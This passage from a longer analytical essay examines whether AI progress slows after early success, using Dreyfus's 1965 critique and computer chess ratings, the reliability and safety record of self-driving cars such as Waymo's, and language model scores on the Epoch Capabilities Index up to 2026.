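Each study summarises many years with a single rate, so neither can show whether compute or technique caused the slowdown after 2015. However, Hernandez and Brown describe the efficiency gains up to 2019 as surprisingly regular. If that is right, researchers kept finding ways to reach AlexNet's accuracy with less compute at about the same pace, while the winning error in the contest fell more slowly.

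## Early AI programs and computer chess

In 1965, when AI research was about ten years old, Dreyfus described the pattern of early success followed by difficulty. Writing for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, he drew on programs that played games, solved problems, translated languages and recognised patterns. Decades of chess ratings now make it possible to check what he inferred from the first few years.

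Dreyfus's main target was Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. In 1957, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new theorem. He also expected computers to write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology to take the form of programs. Dreyfus judged the field only against its own researchers' expectations, so his evidence shows that AI disappointed its founders, but not that its progress slowed.

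### The record in 1965

In 1956, a program at Los Alamos played poor but legal chess on a six-by-six board and beat a beginner. A year later, Alex Bernstein's program for an IBM computer played two passable amateur games on a full board. Simon and his colleagues Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw presented a more elaborate program in 1958, but a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves in October 1960. Dreyfus wrote that the program had not improved in the previous five years and that no chess program could yet play even amateur chess. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves called the play of all three programs mediocre.

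The same three researchers had an early success with the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the logical foundations of mathematics. It used heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing which steps to try. The logician Hao Wang then wrote a program that proved all 52 in less than five minutes without heuristics. Dreyfus took this as evidence that the heuristics were unnecessary. But going from 38 theorems to 52 is also progress through better technique, so it fits poorly under his heading "Signs of stagnation".

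Herbert Gelernter's geometry program of 1959 is a better example for Dreyfus. It proved simple theorems, such as the equality of the two base angles of an isosceles triangle. W. Ross Ashby, a leading researcher, praised that proof and said the greatest mathematicians had missed it for 2,000 years, but Pappus had published it in about AD 300. In 1960, Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years. No machine had done so by 1963.

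Machine translation was the most expensive disappointment. In 1954, Anthony Oettinger produced the first mechanical dictionary, which translated texts word by word. Over the next ten years, five government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research. Programs still could not use context to choose the right translation of a word, nor could they work out the structure of sentences that people found clear.

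Yehoshua Bar-Hillel surveyed the field in 1960 and explained why researchers had expected a working system soon. They had solved a large number of problems in the first year, but these were "just the simplest ones", and the few that remained were very hard. His explanation applies to any project in which people solve the easy problems first. If a task consists of ten problems and each takes twice as long as the one before, a team that has solved eight of them has done about a quarter of the work.

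Two of Dreyfus's examples do not fit the pattern he described. Arthur Samuel's checkers program was already fairly good in 1955 and, after several improvements, beat a former Connecticut champion. Dreyfus also acknowledged that pattern recognition had no easy early successes.

### Harder progress or a dead end

Dreyfus asked whether the difficulties meant that progress in AI was like accelerating towards the speed of light, where each further gain takes more effort but is in the right direction, or like climbing a tree to reach the moon. The climber can report progress all the way to the top, but he can't reach the moon by climbing.

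Hubert Dreyfus thought AI's early gains would not lead to human-level intelligence, and chess was one of his reasons. A human player first notices a promising part of the board, such as an undefended rook, and only then works through particular moves and replies. Dreyfus called these "zeroing in" and "counting out", and argued that programs could only count out.

The number of possible move sequences in chess grows very quickly as a program looks further ahead. If each player has about 30 legal moves, there are 900 possible sequences of two moves and 729 million sequences of six. A program that examined all of them would need a computer 30 times as fast to look one move further ahead in the same time. It can save time by ignoring moves that look weak, but it may then miss the winning one. It must also evaluate the positions it reaches, which is difficult because whether a piece is in danger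 can depend on everything else on the board.

Dreyfus conceded that this was "only a practical objection" for a finite game like chess, because a computer could in principle work through every sequence. But he grouped chess with tasks on which significant progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", and concluded that "the boundary is near". In the meantime, he recommended combining people with computers. He thought a chess player who picked out the interesting part of the board and let a machine count out the moves would be a formidable opponent.

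### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote a long and scornful reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He denied that the field was stagnating and complained that Dreyfus had never said how to measure its progress. Most of Dreyfus's evidence came from an anthology of very early papers. The chess programs in it had played so few games that they were almost certainly still full of programming errors.

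Papert's most important objection was that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. Even if the tasks had been too hard for the machines of the 1950s, a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might manage them. Papert also found an error of scale in Dreyfus's account of why checkers was easier than chess. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities up to twenty moves ahead. With only five choices at each move, there would be about 95 trillion sequences, which would take three years to explore at a million a second.

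While another of Dreyfus's articles was in press, Papert arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus lost badly. He protested that his remark about amateur chess described the programs of the time and was not a prediction. Papert replied that if Mac Hack was a significant development, Dreyfus's method had put the boundary in the wrong place. If it was not significant because it couldn't beat the world champion, Papert argued, then the boundary lay beyond the ability of most people and gave researchers no reason to stop.

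Papert listed four kinds of obstacle to building intelligent machines: absolute limits on what any finite machine can do, gaps in theory, and shortages of money and of talented people. He thought money and people mattered most. Dreyfus had contrasted the slow development of machines that read print with the rapid progress of the moon landing project. Papert answered that the moon project had about 10,000 times the research budget, and that a print reader was useful only if it cost less per word than a human typist.

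He was right that Dreyfus had no measure of progress, but his own claim of steady progress needed one too. Outside games and robotics, he offered few examples of machines improving.

### Dreyfus as a forecaster

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh were later kinder to Dreyfus. In *AI prediction case study 2*, they call his paper astonishingly prescient for the work of an outsider. He expected the optimism of 1965 to fade and saw that ambiguity in language would give computers serious trouble. They think he went wrong mainly by taking his predictions to extremes, especially in claiming that the boundary was near and that the long-term hope lay in "non-digital automata".

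Muehlhauser (2016) found that historians of AI disagreed about whether Dreyfus had been perceptive or badly informed. He suspected Dreyfus had been badly informed until he read the paper, and then judged its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He thinks that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one programmed with the methods of the time. That reading is more favorable to the paper, but it is hard to reconcile with Dreyfus's call for non-digital machines. Muehlhauser admits he can't know how persuasive he would have found the paper if he hadn't known what happened over the next 50 years.

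A reader of *AI prediction case study 2* objected that there was little to learn from someone who always answers "never". Such a forecaster is right whenever progress is slow. Dreyfus's defenders replied that he had also explained why progress would be slow. His explanations can be useful even if his record is not, but a single success does not show that he could tell a temporary difficulty from a permanent one, and the game against Mac Hack suggests that he could not.

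Simon's forecasts were not typical of the field by the early 1970s. Muehlhauser cites a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 42 per cent expected them to take more than 50 years.

Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, argues that Dreyfus's pattern has returned almost exactly every 30 years, in 1958, 1988 and 2018. The evidence for a regular cycle is weak, because there are only three cases and the dates refer to waves of philosophical criticism rather than measured slowdowns. Chauvet also dates Dreyfus's conclusions to 1958, seven years too early.

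### Chess ratings after 1984

The table shows some landmarks in computer chess.

| Year | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Los Alamos program | beat a beginner on a small board |
| 1960 | Newell, Shaw and Simon's program | lost to a ten-year-old novice |
| 1967 | Mac Hack | beat Dreyfus |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | rating of 1631 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov |
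| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | rating of 2902, above any human's |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | rating of 3238 |

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examines the best chess program's Elo rating in each year from 1984 to 2018 and finds that it rose in nearly a straight line. Between 1984 and 2006, the gain averaged 58 points a year. The ratings come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard computers and occasionally moves to faster ones.

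The largest jump came in 2008, when the association introduced a much stronger version of Rybka and faster computers at the same time. It equaled about four years of normal progress. The average program on the association's list gained 120 points in that update. On rival lists that had not changed their hardware, the jump was about 120 points smaller, so the faster computers probably account for 120 points of the jump and the new software for the rest.

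Over these 34 years, the association's ratings do not show a fast phase followed by a slow one. They do not cover the years Dreyfus wrote about, so they can't show whether progress slowed between 1958 and 1965. If it did, the slow phase ended within a few years.

Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline. AI Impacts notes that the match did not prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player. The score corresponds to a lead of 58 rating points, but with only six games, the true difference could easily be more than 100 points higher or lower. The best program's rating did not pass the highest human rating until 2006, 39 years after the deadline.

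### Faster computers and better software

Chess programs improved because computers became faster and programmers wrote better software. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano (2021) suggested a third cause, that newer software is better suited to faster computers, and offered a prize for experiments that would separate the three. One such experiment slows down a new program until it plays level with an old one on the old one's hardware, which measures how much software has improved for the computers of that time. Speeding up the old program until it matches the new one on modern hardware also counts the gains from adapting to faster machines.

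In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, the amateur experimenter hippke (2021) matched Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, against Stockfish 13, one of the strongest programs of 2021, on the same modern computer. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none, which puts it 941 rating points behind, give or take 63. Stockfish was rated 3630 at that speed, so Rebel's rating was 2689. On a 1994 Pentium computer, Rebel had been rated 2415. About 200 times as much computing therefore added 274 points, or 36 for each doubling.

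The new program on the new computer was rated 1,215 points higher than the old program on the old one. Faster hardware accounts for 23 per cent of the gap and better software for 77 per cent. However, the two ratings come from different lists, and nobody has checked how well their scales agree. If the scales differed by 100 points, the hardware's share could be as low as 16 per cent or as high as 28.

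Over a shorter period, hardware mattered more. Between 2013 and 2021, good home computers became about eight times as fast. This raised the rating of Stockfish 3, the 2013 version, by 189 points, or 63 per doubling, which was half of the 379-point gap between it and Stockfish 13. The gap is 631 points in tests between versions of Stockfish, which would reduce hardware's share to 30 per cent, but hippke considers those results inflated. All these games were very short, so hardware's share might differ at tournament speed.

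Hardware's share of the gains in playing strength depends on the period, so no single percentage describes the whole history of computer chess. Each further doubling of speed adds fewer rating points, and an old program on a far faster computer is already well into the range where extra speed helps little.

Software gains can also be measured by how much less computing a newer program needs to play equally well. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much as Stockfish 13, so algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 19 months. Rebel needed about 800 times as much as Stockfish 13, or 21 seconds per move against 0.026 seconds. That is a doubling about every 2.8 years over 27 years. The two comparisons used different levels of play, so they do not show that software improved faster in recent years.

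Part of the latest gain came from training neural networks, which takes computing that a comparison of thinking times leaves out. For decades, chess programs judged positions with formulas written by people. In 2017, the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which used a neural network that had learned to judge positions by playing against itself. Stockfish has also used a neural network by default since version 12, released in 2020. As with the frozen text encoders in image generators, some of what looks like better technique is the result of computing done earlier.

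The reverse experiment gives a new program less computing. In an earlier post, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke repeatedly halved the number of positions that Stockfish 8, which had no neural network, could examine per move. After 12 halvings, its rating had fallen from 3302 to 1903. The individual steps are noisy, so the table averages them in groups of four.

| Positions examined per move | Rating at the lower and upper end | Average gain per doubling |
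|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,300 | 1903 to 2802 | 225 points |
| 68,300 to 1.1 million | 2802 to 3205 | 101 points |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 24 points |

Doubling the speed at the slow end added about nine times as many points as doubling it at the fast end. This may be partly because no program can do better than perfect play, and two programs close to it would mostly draw. How soon extra speed stops helping much also depends on the software. Another program, Houdini 3, gained at least 70 points per doubling up to about four million positions per move, while the gains of Stockfish 8 fell below that level at about one million.

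Computer speed grew exponentially for decades, but faster hardware alone would have produced smaller and smaller gains in rating. The Swedish ratings rose in a nearly straight line, probably because programmers also kept improving the software.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* also estimates that a good home computer from about 1997 could have matched Kasparov if it had run the later program Stockfish 8. With the software of their own time, home computers reached that level only in about 2006. The 1997 date is rough, because matching a processor's speed to a year can be off by a factor of a few, and an earlier version of the estimate gave 1994. Still, it suggests that Deep Blue needed a supercomputer largely because better software did not yet exist.

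### What became of Dreyfus's boundary

For chess, the comparison with the speed of light was more accurate than the one with the tree. Deep Blue and Stockfish 8 won by counting out, using very fast searches to make up for fairly crude formulas for judging positions. Each gain took more computing than the last, but the method kept working until programs were better than every human player. Dreyfus was right that Simon's date was far too early but wrong that chess needed a different kind of machine, since digital computers were beating the best players before programs began to use neural networks to judge positions.

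Chess may not be a typical case. One reader of Christiano's post pointed out that if a task has a long record of steady improvement, then by definition researchers did not solve it in a single leap. Choosing chess for its long record therefore biases the evidence toward gradual progress.

Dreyfus's view that success at one kind of task is little evidence of success at another has held up better. Muehlhauser reports that some early researchers believed a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. But the way the chess program Stockfish searches for good moves doesn't help translate a sentence.

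Dreyfus was also right about translation. An official American committee concluded in 1966 that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". The government then cancelled its funding for translation projects, so the slow progress that followed had both financial and technical causes. Translating word by word from a dictionary was a dead end of the kind he had in mind. Programs that could translate most passages well enough to be understood came decades later and used other methods, but they still ran on digital computers.

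Dreyfus had quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who thought that tasks such as translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which no single component has a simple, easily described function. Neural networks fit that description well, but they run on ordinary digital hardware.

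## Self-driving cars

A self-driving car has to be very reliable before it can carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, whereas a chess program can lose thousands of games while its programmers improve it. Reaching that level of reliability took far longer than the early demonstrations suggested.

### The early demonstrations

On 23 July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, two roboticists from Pittsburgh, set off for San Diego in a modified Pontiac. A program called RALPH found the road in video images and steered, while the men worked the throttle and brake, according to Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*. Two years later, *The 1997 Automated Highway Free Agent Demonstration* (Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau, 1997) described two cars and two city buses, all fully automated, that kept their distance, changed lanes and detected obstacles.

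DARPA, the research agency of the American defence department, then held races for driverless vehicles. In March 2004 it offered $1 million to the winner of a desert race from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. None of the 15 finalists finished, and the best vehicle covered 7.3 miles. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's car won in 6 hours and 53 minutes. The longest distance had grown 18-fold in 19 months. This was a fast phase, but the length of the course limited the distance a car could record.

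The November 2007 race took place at a former air force base, where cars had to merge, pass, park and cross intersections. DARPA calls it the first time that autonomous vehicles dealt with both manned and unmanned traffic in a city setting. Of the 89 teams that applied, 35 were invited to the qualifying event. Six cars finished the race, the first in just over four hours.

Thirteen years passed before Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened driverless rides to the general public. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* dates the opening to October 2020.

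### What companies promised

Between 2012 and 2019, several companies announced dates. The table lists some of the best-known forecasts. A robotaxi is a taxi without a driver.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | ordinary people will have access within five years | Waymo opened to the public after eight years |
| August 2013 | Nissan | several self-driving models by 2020 | Nissan sold only driver assistance |
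| August 2016 | Ford | a ride service in 2021, using cars without steering wheels | Argo AI, the developer Ford backed, closed in 2022 |
| October 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | a drive across the United States without human control by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the deadline |
| November 2017 | General Motors | a large robotaxi service in dense cities in 2019 | a small service opened in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding it in 2024 |
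| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small pilot in Austin in June 2025 |

All six predicted dates were too early, but the list isn't a fair sample, since people remember bold promises that failed. Companies also had reasons to name early dates, which attract investors and staff.

Pomerleau's forecasts were somewhat better. In 2015 he told Carnegie Mellon University that in 1995 he and his colleagues had expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years. He now thought commercially available vehicles were still five or ten years away. The first forecast was at least five years too early. The second was right if driverless taxis count as commercially available, but wrong so far if the term means a car that people can buy and that drives itself anywhere unsupervised.

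### Counting reliability in nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode in one of Google's cars around Palo Alto in about 2014. It drove perfectly, and he thought a product was very close. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he explained the long wait since then as a "march of nines". A system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, one that works 99 per cent has two, and so on. He said each nine takes the same amount of work.

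If he is right, steady progress will look like a slowdown, as it does on any percentage score near its maximum. The second nine raises the success rate by nine percentage points, from 90% to 99%, the third by 0.9 and the fourth by 0.09. This explanation doesn't require the work to get harder, unlike Bar-Hillel's account of machine translation, in which the easy problems came first.

A self-driving car can be much less reliable in a demonstration than in a taxi service, which makes the same trip thousands of times a day. A car that fails once in 100 miles on average will complete a 30-mile drive without failing about 74 per cent of the time. If it fails, the developer can repeat the drive and show a successful attempt.

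How many nines of reliability a service needs depends on what counts as a failure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports data from California's utilities regulator for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo's remote staff had to help its cars 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, and the cars had 6.0 collisions per million miles, counting any contact. The table compares these rates with Waymo's own figure for injury crashes, as reported by Auto.cz, and the US traffic death rate for 2013.

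| Failure | Rate | Miles without such a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo car needs remote help | 4.9 per 1,000 miles | 99.5% |
| Waymo car touches something | 6.0 per million miles | 99.9994% |
| Waymo car is in an injury crash | 0.68 per million miles | 99.99993% |
| Someone dies, all American driving | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 99.9999989% |

Waymo's cars therefore have two, five or six nines, depending on which kind of failure is counted. Karpathy did not define a nine, and he was unsure whether Tesla had gained two or three in his five years there. His rule that each nine takes equal work is an experienced engineer's impression, unsupported by measurements. It is also a poor guide to calendar time, which depends on how many people a company can hire and how many cars it can test.

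He also suspected that more people were helping driverless cars remotely than passengers realise, though he said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. The California figures come to about four interventions per 100 rides. Remote help lets a company open a service before its software can handle every situation, provided the car can recognise trouble and stop safely.

Patel suggested to Karpathy that much of the decade went instead into teaching cars to recognise their surroundings and respond sensibly to unfamiliar scenes. Newer general-purpose models already have much of that ability, he argued, so other uses of AI need not take as long. Karpathy doubted that the models had learned so much. Waymo's expansion gives Patel's view some support. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports that the company added seven cities in the year to March 2026. But most of its cities have warm weather, and a new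 city still requires permits, cars and local staff.

### How many miles would prove it?

Very rare failures also take a long time to measure. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do.

Suppose that a car has the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The chance that it completes one mile without a death, R, is 0.999999989, and the chance that it completes n miles without one is R^n. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a car is no worse than this, n must be large enough that a car with exactly the human rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through. This gives

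n = ln(1-0.95)/ln(R)

The numerator is about -3.00 and the denominator is about -1.09 × 10^-8, so n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the cars would have to be involved in roughly 96 deaths. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives a required distance of only 3.9 million miles without an injury.

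*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates, including RAND's, rely on a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't apply to the 275-million-mile figure, which Kalra and Paddock calculated with an exact formula. They used the bell curve only where they expected more than 30 failures.

They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe in this way before selling rides. Waymo instead opened its service first and collected most of the miles with it. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, the last 50 million in three months, so the total must have passed 275 million in July.

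This does not complete RAND's test. The formula requires that nobody die, and in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. Waymo did not cause the crash, but the human death rate includes crashes regardless of fault. The formula also assumes that one unchanging driver drove all the miles, while Waymo has revised its software many times. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that the company still has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately.

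### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo opened its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 American cities, according to Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Las Vegas became the 15th later that month. The company has about 4,000 cars.

Waymo grew very fast at first. Its cars had driven one million miles without a human driver by January 2023 (*First Million Rider-Only Miles*, 2023) and 96 million by June 2025. Paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026. Six months later, the company was still reporting "more than 500,000".

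The California data confirm that growth slowed there. Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, which was 50 per cent more than a year before but only 8 per cent above the previous peak, in April. Over the whole quarter, rides fell 3 per cent from the quarter before. Hubbard links the weak summer to a pause of more than two months in freeway driving. Waymo's cars drove 47.9 per cent of their miles without a passenger, which may mean that the fleet had grown faster than demand.

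Over the same months, reported collisions fell from about 10 per million miles to 6.0, the lowest rate in the seven quarters on record. Extra driving without passengers can't explain the whole drop, because collisions per ride also fell, by about 29 per cent. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, but the flat number of rides doesn't show that the technology had stopped improving.

The best independent comparison with human drivers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It compared 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same areas and years. Per million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police, and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate of injury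 crashes was 81 per cent lower.

ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the results varied between cities. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The IIHS researchers had to judge which of the minor incidents in federal records a human driver would have reported. Of 736 crashes, including some that involved other companies' vehicles, they kept only 22 per cent.

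A peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's staff, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covering 56.7 million miles, also found lower injury rates than among human drivers. The company's later figures, for all 271.3 million miles, show injury crashes 82 per cent below the human rate and crashes with serious or fatal injuries 95 per cent below it. These figures exclude freeways and come from places where it rarely snows. They also include an estimate of unreported injury crashes, without which the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly 75 per cent.

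Some critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that the comparison mostly shows the benefit of automatic emergency braking, because the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers. This objection matters to anyone choosing between a Waymo and a new car with a careful driver, but it is less relevant to whether Waymo's cars are safer than the traffic around them. The evidence on injuries supports the claim that they are.

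Other American services are much smaller. As of March 2026, Tesla did not have the permits required for fully driverless operation in California. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go reported 1.4 million rides in the first quarter of 2025, according to R&D World. Even Waymo, which has recently driven 50 million miles a quarter, accounts for less than a ten-thousandth of the miles driven in the United States.

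### Compute, data and better sensors

Waymo has published one detailed study of how its models improve with scale. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 Transformers with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters on 447,000 hours of human driving. Each model received five seconds of information about the road, traffic lights and the movements of nearby road users. It then predicted how eight of those road users would move over the next 11 seconds, one small step at a time, much as a language model predicts words.

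Prediction error fell roughly as a power law as training compute grew more than a hundredfold. Near the upper end of that range, error fell more slowly than this, and a power law with a floor fitted the results better. Baniodeh and colleagues do not know whether the floor reflects how unpredictable people are or the limits of their data and of what the models could perceive.

With ten times the compute, the best model was about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. It was still about 50 times smaller than the best language model for the same compute, which is useful because a car has to react quickly. Most driving is uneventful, so a model may need a lot of data to cover enough rare situations.

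The more important test put the models in control of a simulated car for 30 seconds. A run failed if the car caused a collision or covered much more or less distance than a human driver had. Failures also became rarer with more compute and seemed to approach a floor. Earlier researchers had often found that better predictions did not lead to better driving, but they had compared models of different designs, whereas Baniodeh and colleagues changed only the scale.

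Their result complicates the idea that each further nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. Under a power law, each nine multiplies the compute required (by 100 if the exponent is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration), and no amount of compute reduces the failure rate below a floor. Developers who want equal progress for equal work therefore need better techniques, better data or additional safeguards besides more compute. However, most of the simulated failures were far milder than a fatal crash, and the study covers too small a range of compute to establish a power law for them.

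Because all 84 models share one basic design, the study can't show how much of Waymo's progress came from technique. Other research suggests the choice of data matters. Baniodeh and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2024), who found large gains from including more examples of rare situations. They also cite Yao and colleagues (2025), whose largest models overfitted, meaning they learned their training examples too closely.

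Part of the progress came from better and cheaper sensors rather than from compute or technique. Stanford's winning car of 2005 carried five lidars, sensors that measure distance with laser light. By 2007, a much better spinning lidar cost $75,000, while some recent units cost about $150, according to R&D World. At lower prices, companies could afford to put several on every taxi. No published estimate divides the improvement in driverless cars among compute, technique and sensors the way Erdil and Besiroglu divided the gains on ImageNet.

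## Language models: a slow year and a new method

Engineers can use the same measure, such as crashes per million miles, to judge driverless cars for many years. Language models write, program, translate and solve mathematics problems, and the best models soon score close to the maximum on almost any single test of these skills. Comparing the models of 2023 with those of 2026 therefore requires a measure that links many tests.

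### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one score, based on its results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* put the number of benchmarks at nearly 40, and it has since passed 50. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a logistic curve that relates the score to a model's general capability. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and the curve has the form

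expected score = 1/(1+e^(-a(C-D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the steepness of the curve. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2. Models with capabilities of 140, 150 and 160 should score 12, 50 and 88 per cent. With a steepness of 0.1, the same models would score 27, 50 and 73 per cent. A steeper benchmark is better at separating models of similar capability, but it saturates sooner.

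A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the recorded scores. Two models can be compared even if they weren't scored on the same tests, because models released between them were scored on some of each one's tests. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Every other score can shift a little when Epoch adds results. For example, Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8, and a later edition gives 126.2.

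The index has no maximum, which removes one common cause of apparent slowdowns. The problem of units that Lewis raised remains, because a point near 160 may not represent as much improvement as one near 130.

The table shows the best models over four periods. The scores up to GPT-5 come from Epoch AI's September 2026 edition. The last score comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

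| Period | First model | Last model | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | GPT-4, 126.2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | 3.8 | 3 |
| June to December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | o1, 142.7 | 12.7 | 26 |
| December 2024 to August 2025 | o1, 142.7 | GPT-5, 150.0 | 7.3 | 11 |
| August 2025 to September 2026 | GPT-5, 150.0 | GPT-6 Astra, 166 | 16 | 15 |

The AI company Anthropic made Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI made the other models. With o1, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

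The slow phase came first, the reverse of the popular pattern. GPT-4 kept the top score for almost a year, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a record, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it by 0.3 points in February 2024. How slow that year was depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which is uncertain. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for it runs from 121 to 130, and OpenAI's next version of GPT-4, from June 2023, scored only 121.9. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, starts its series at 122. If 122 is right, the best score rose by about six points a year up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, twice the rate in the table but still less than half the later rate.

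### Progress sped up before reasoning models

Reasoning models alone don't explain the end of the slow phase, because models without reasoning training also began to improve faster. The best score by such a model rose by only 0.3 points in the year to February 2024, then by 11 points in the following year, from Claude 3 Opus to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year and the best other models only six, but Epoch AI gets the lower figure by fitting a single straight line to both the flat year and the fast one.

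Epoch AI estimates that the whole series sped up in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first public reasoning model. The date is uncertain, but the 90 per cent interval ends in August 2024, still before that release. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* makes the same objection about a different measure, noting that several models without built-in reasoning were already on the faster trend.

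The new method probably explains most of the jump to o1, but something else must have started the acceleration. Possible causes include better training data and reinforcement learning that developers applied to ordinary models before they sold anything as a reasoning model.

### Two reports of a plateau

In November 2024, two months after o1-preview came out, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, according to employees. Days later, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Marcus treated The Information's report as confirmation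 that language models had reached diminishing returns. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that there was no wall.

Sutskever's claim was narrower than Marcus's and fits what followed better. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored 137.6, eight points above GPT-4o, the ordinary model OpenAI was selling when the reports appeared. That was the best result for a model without reasoning training, but it was five points below o1, which was two months older. The older method still produced gains, but the new one produced larger gains, and the best overall score kept rising.

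Similar claims returned in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Marcus called the model overdue, overhyped and underwhelming, and the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* whether AI might never get much better. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4, but users had already seen most of that improvement in the models released between them. GPT-5 scored only 2.5 points higher than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

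The critics had noticed a real lull. Between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 Pro in October, the best score rose by 3.2 points, about seven points a year, half the usual rate for reasoning models. Over the next eight months it rose by 12.2 points, a rate of 18 a year, and reached 162.5 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that models improved rapidly in 2025, with higher scores in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics.

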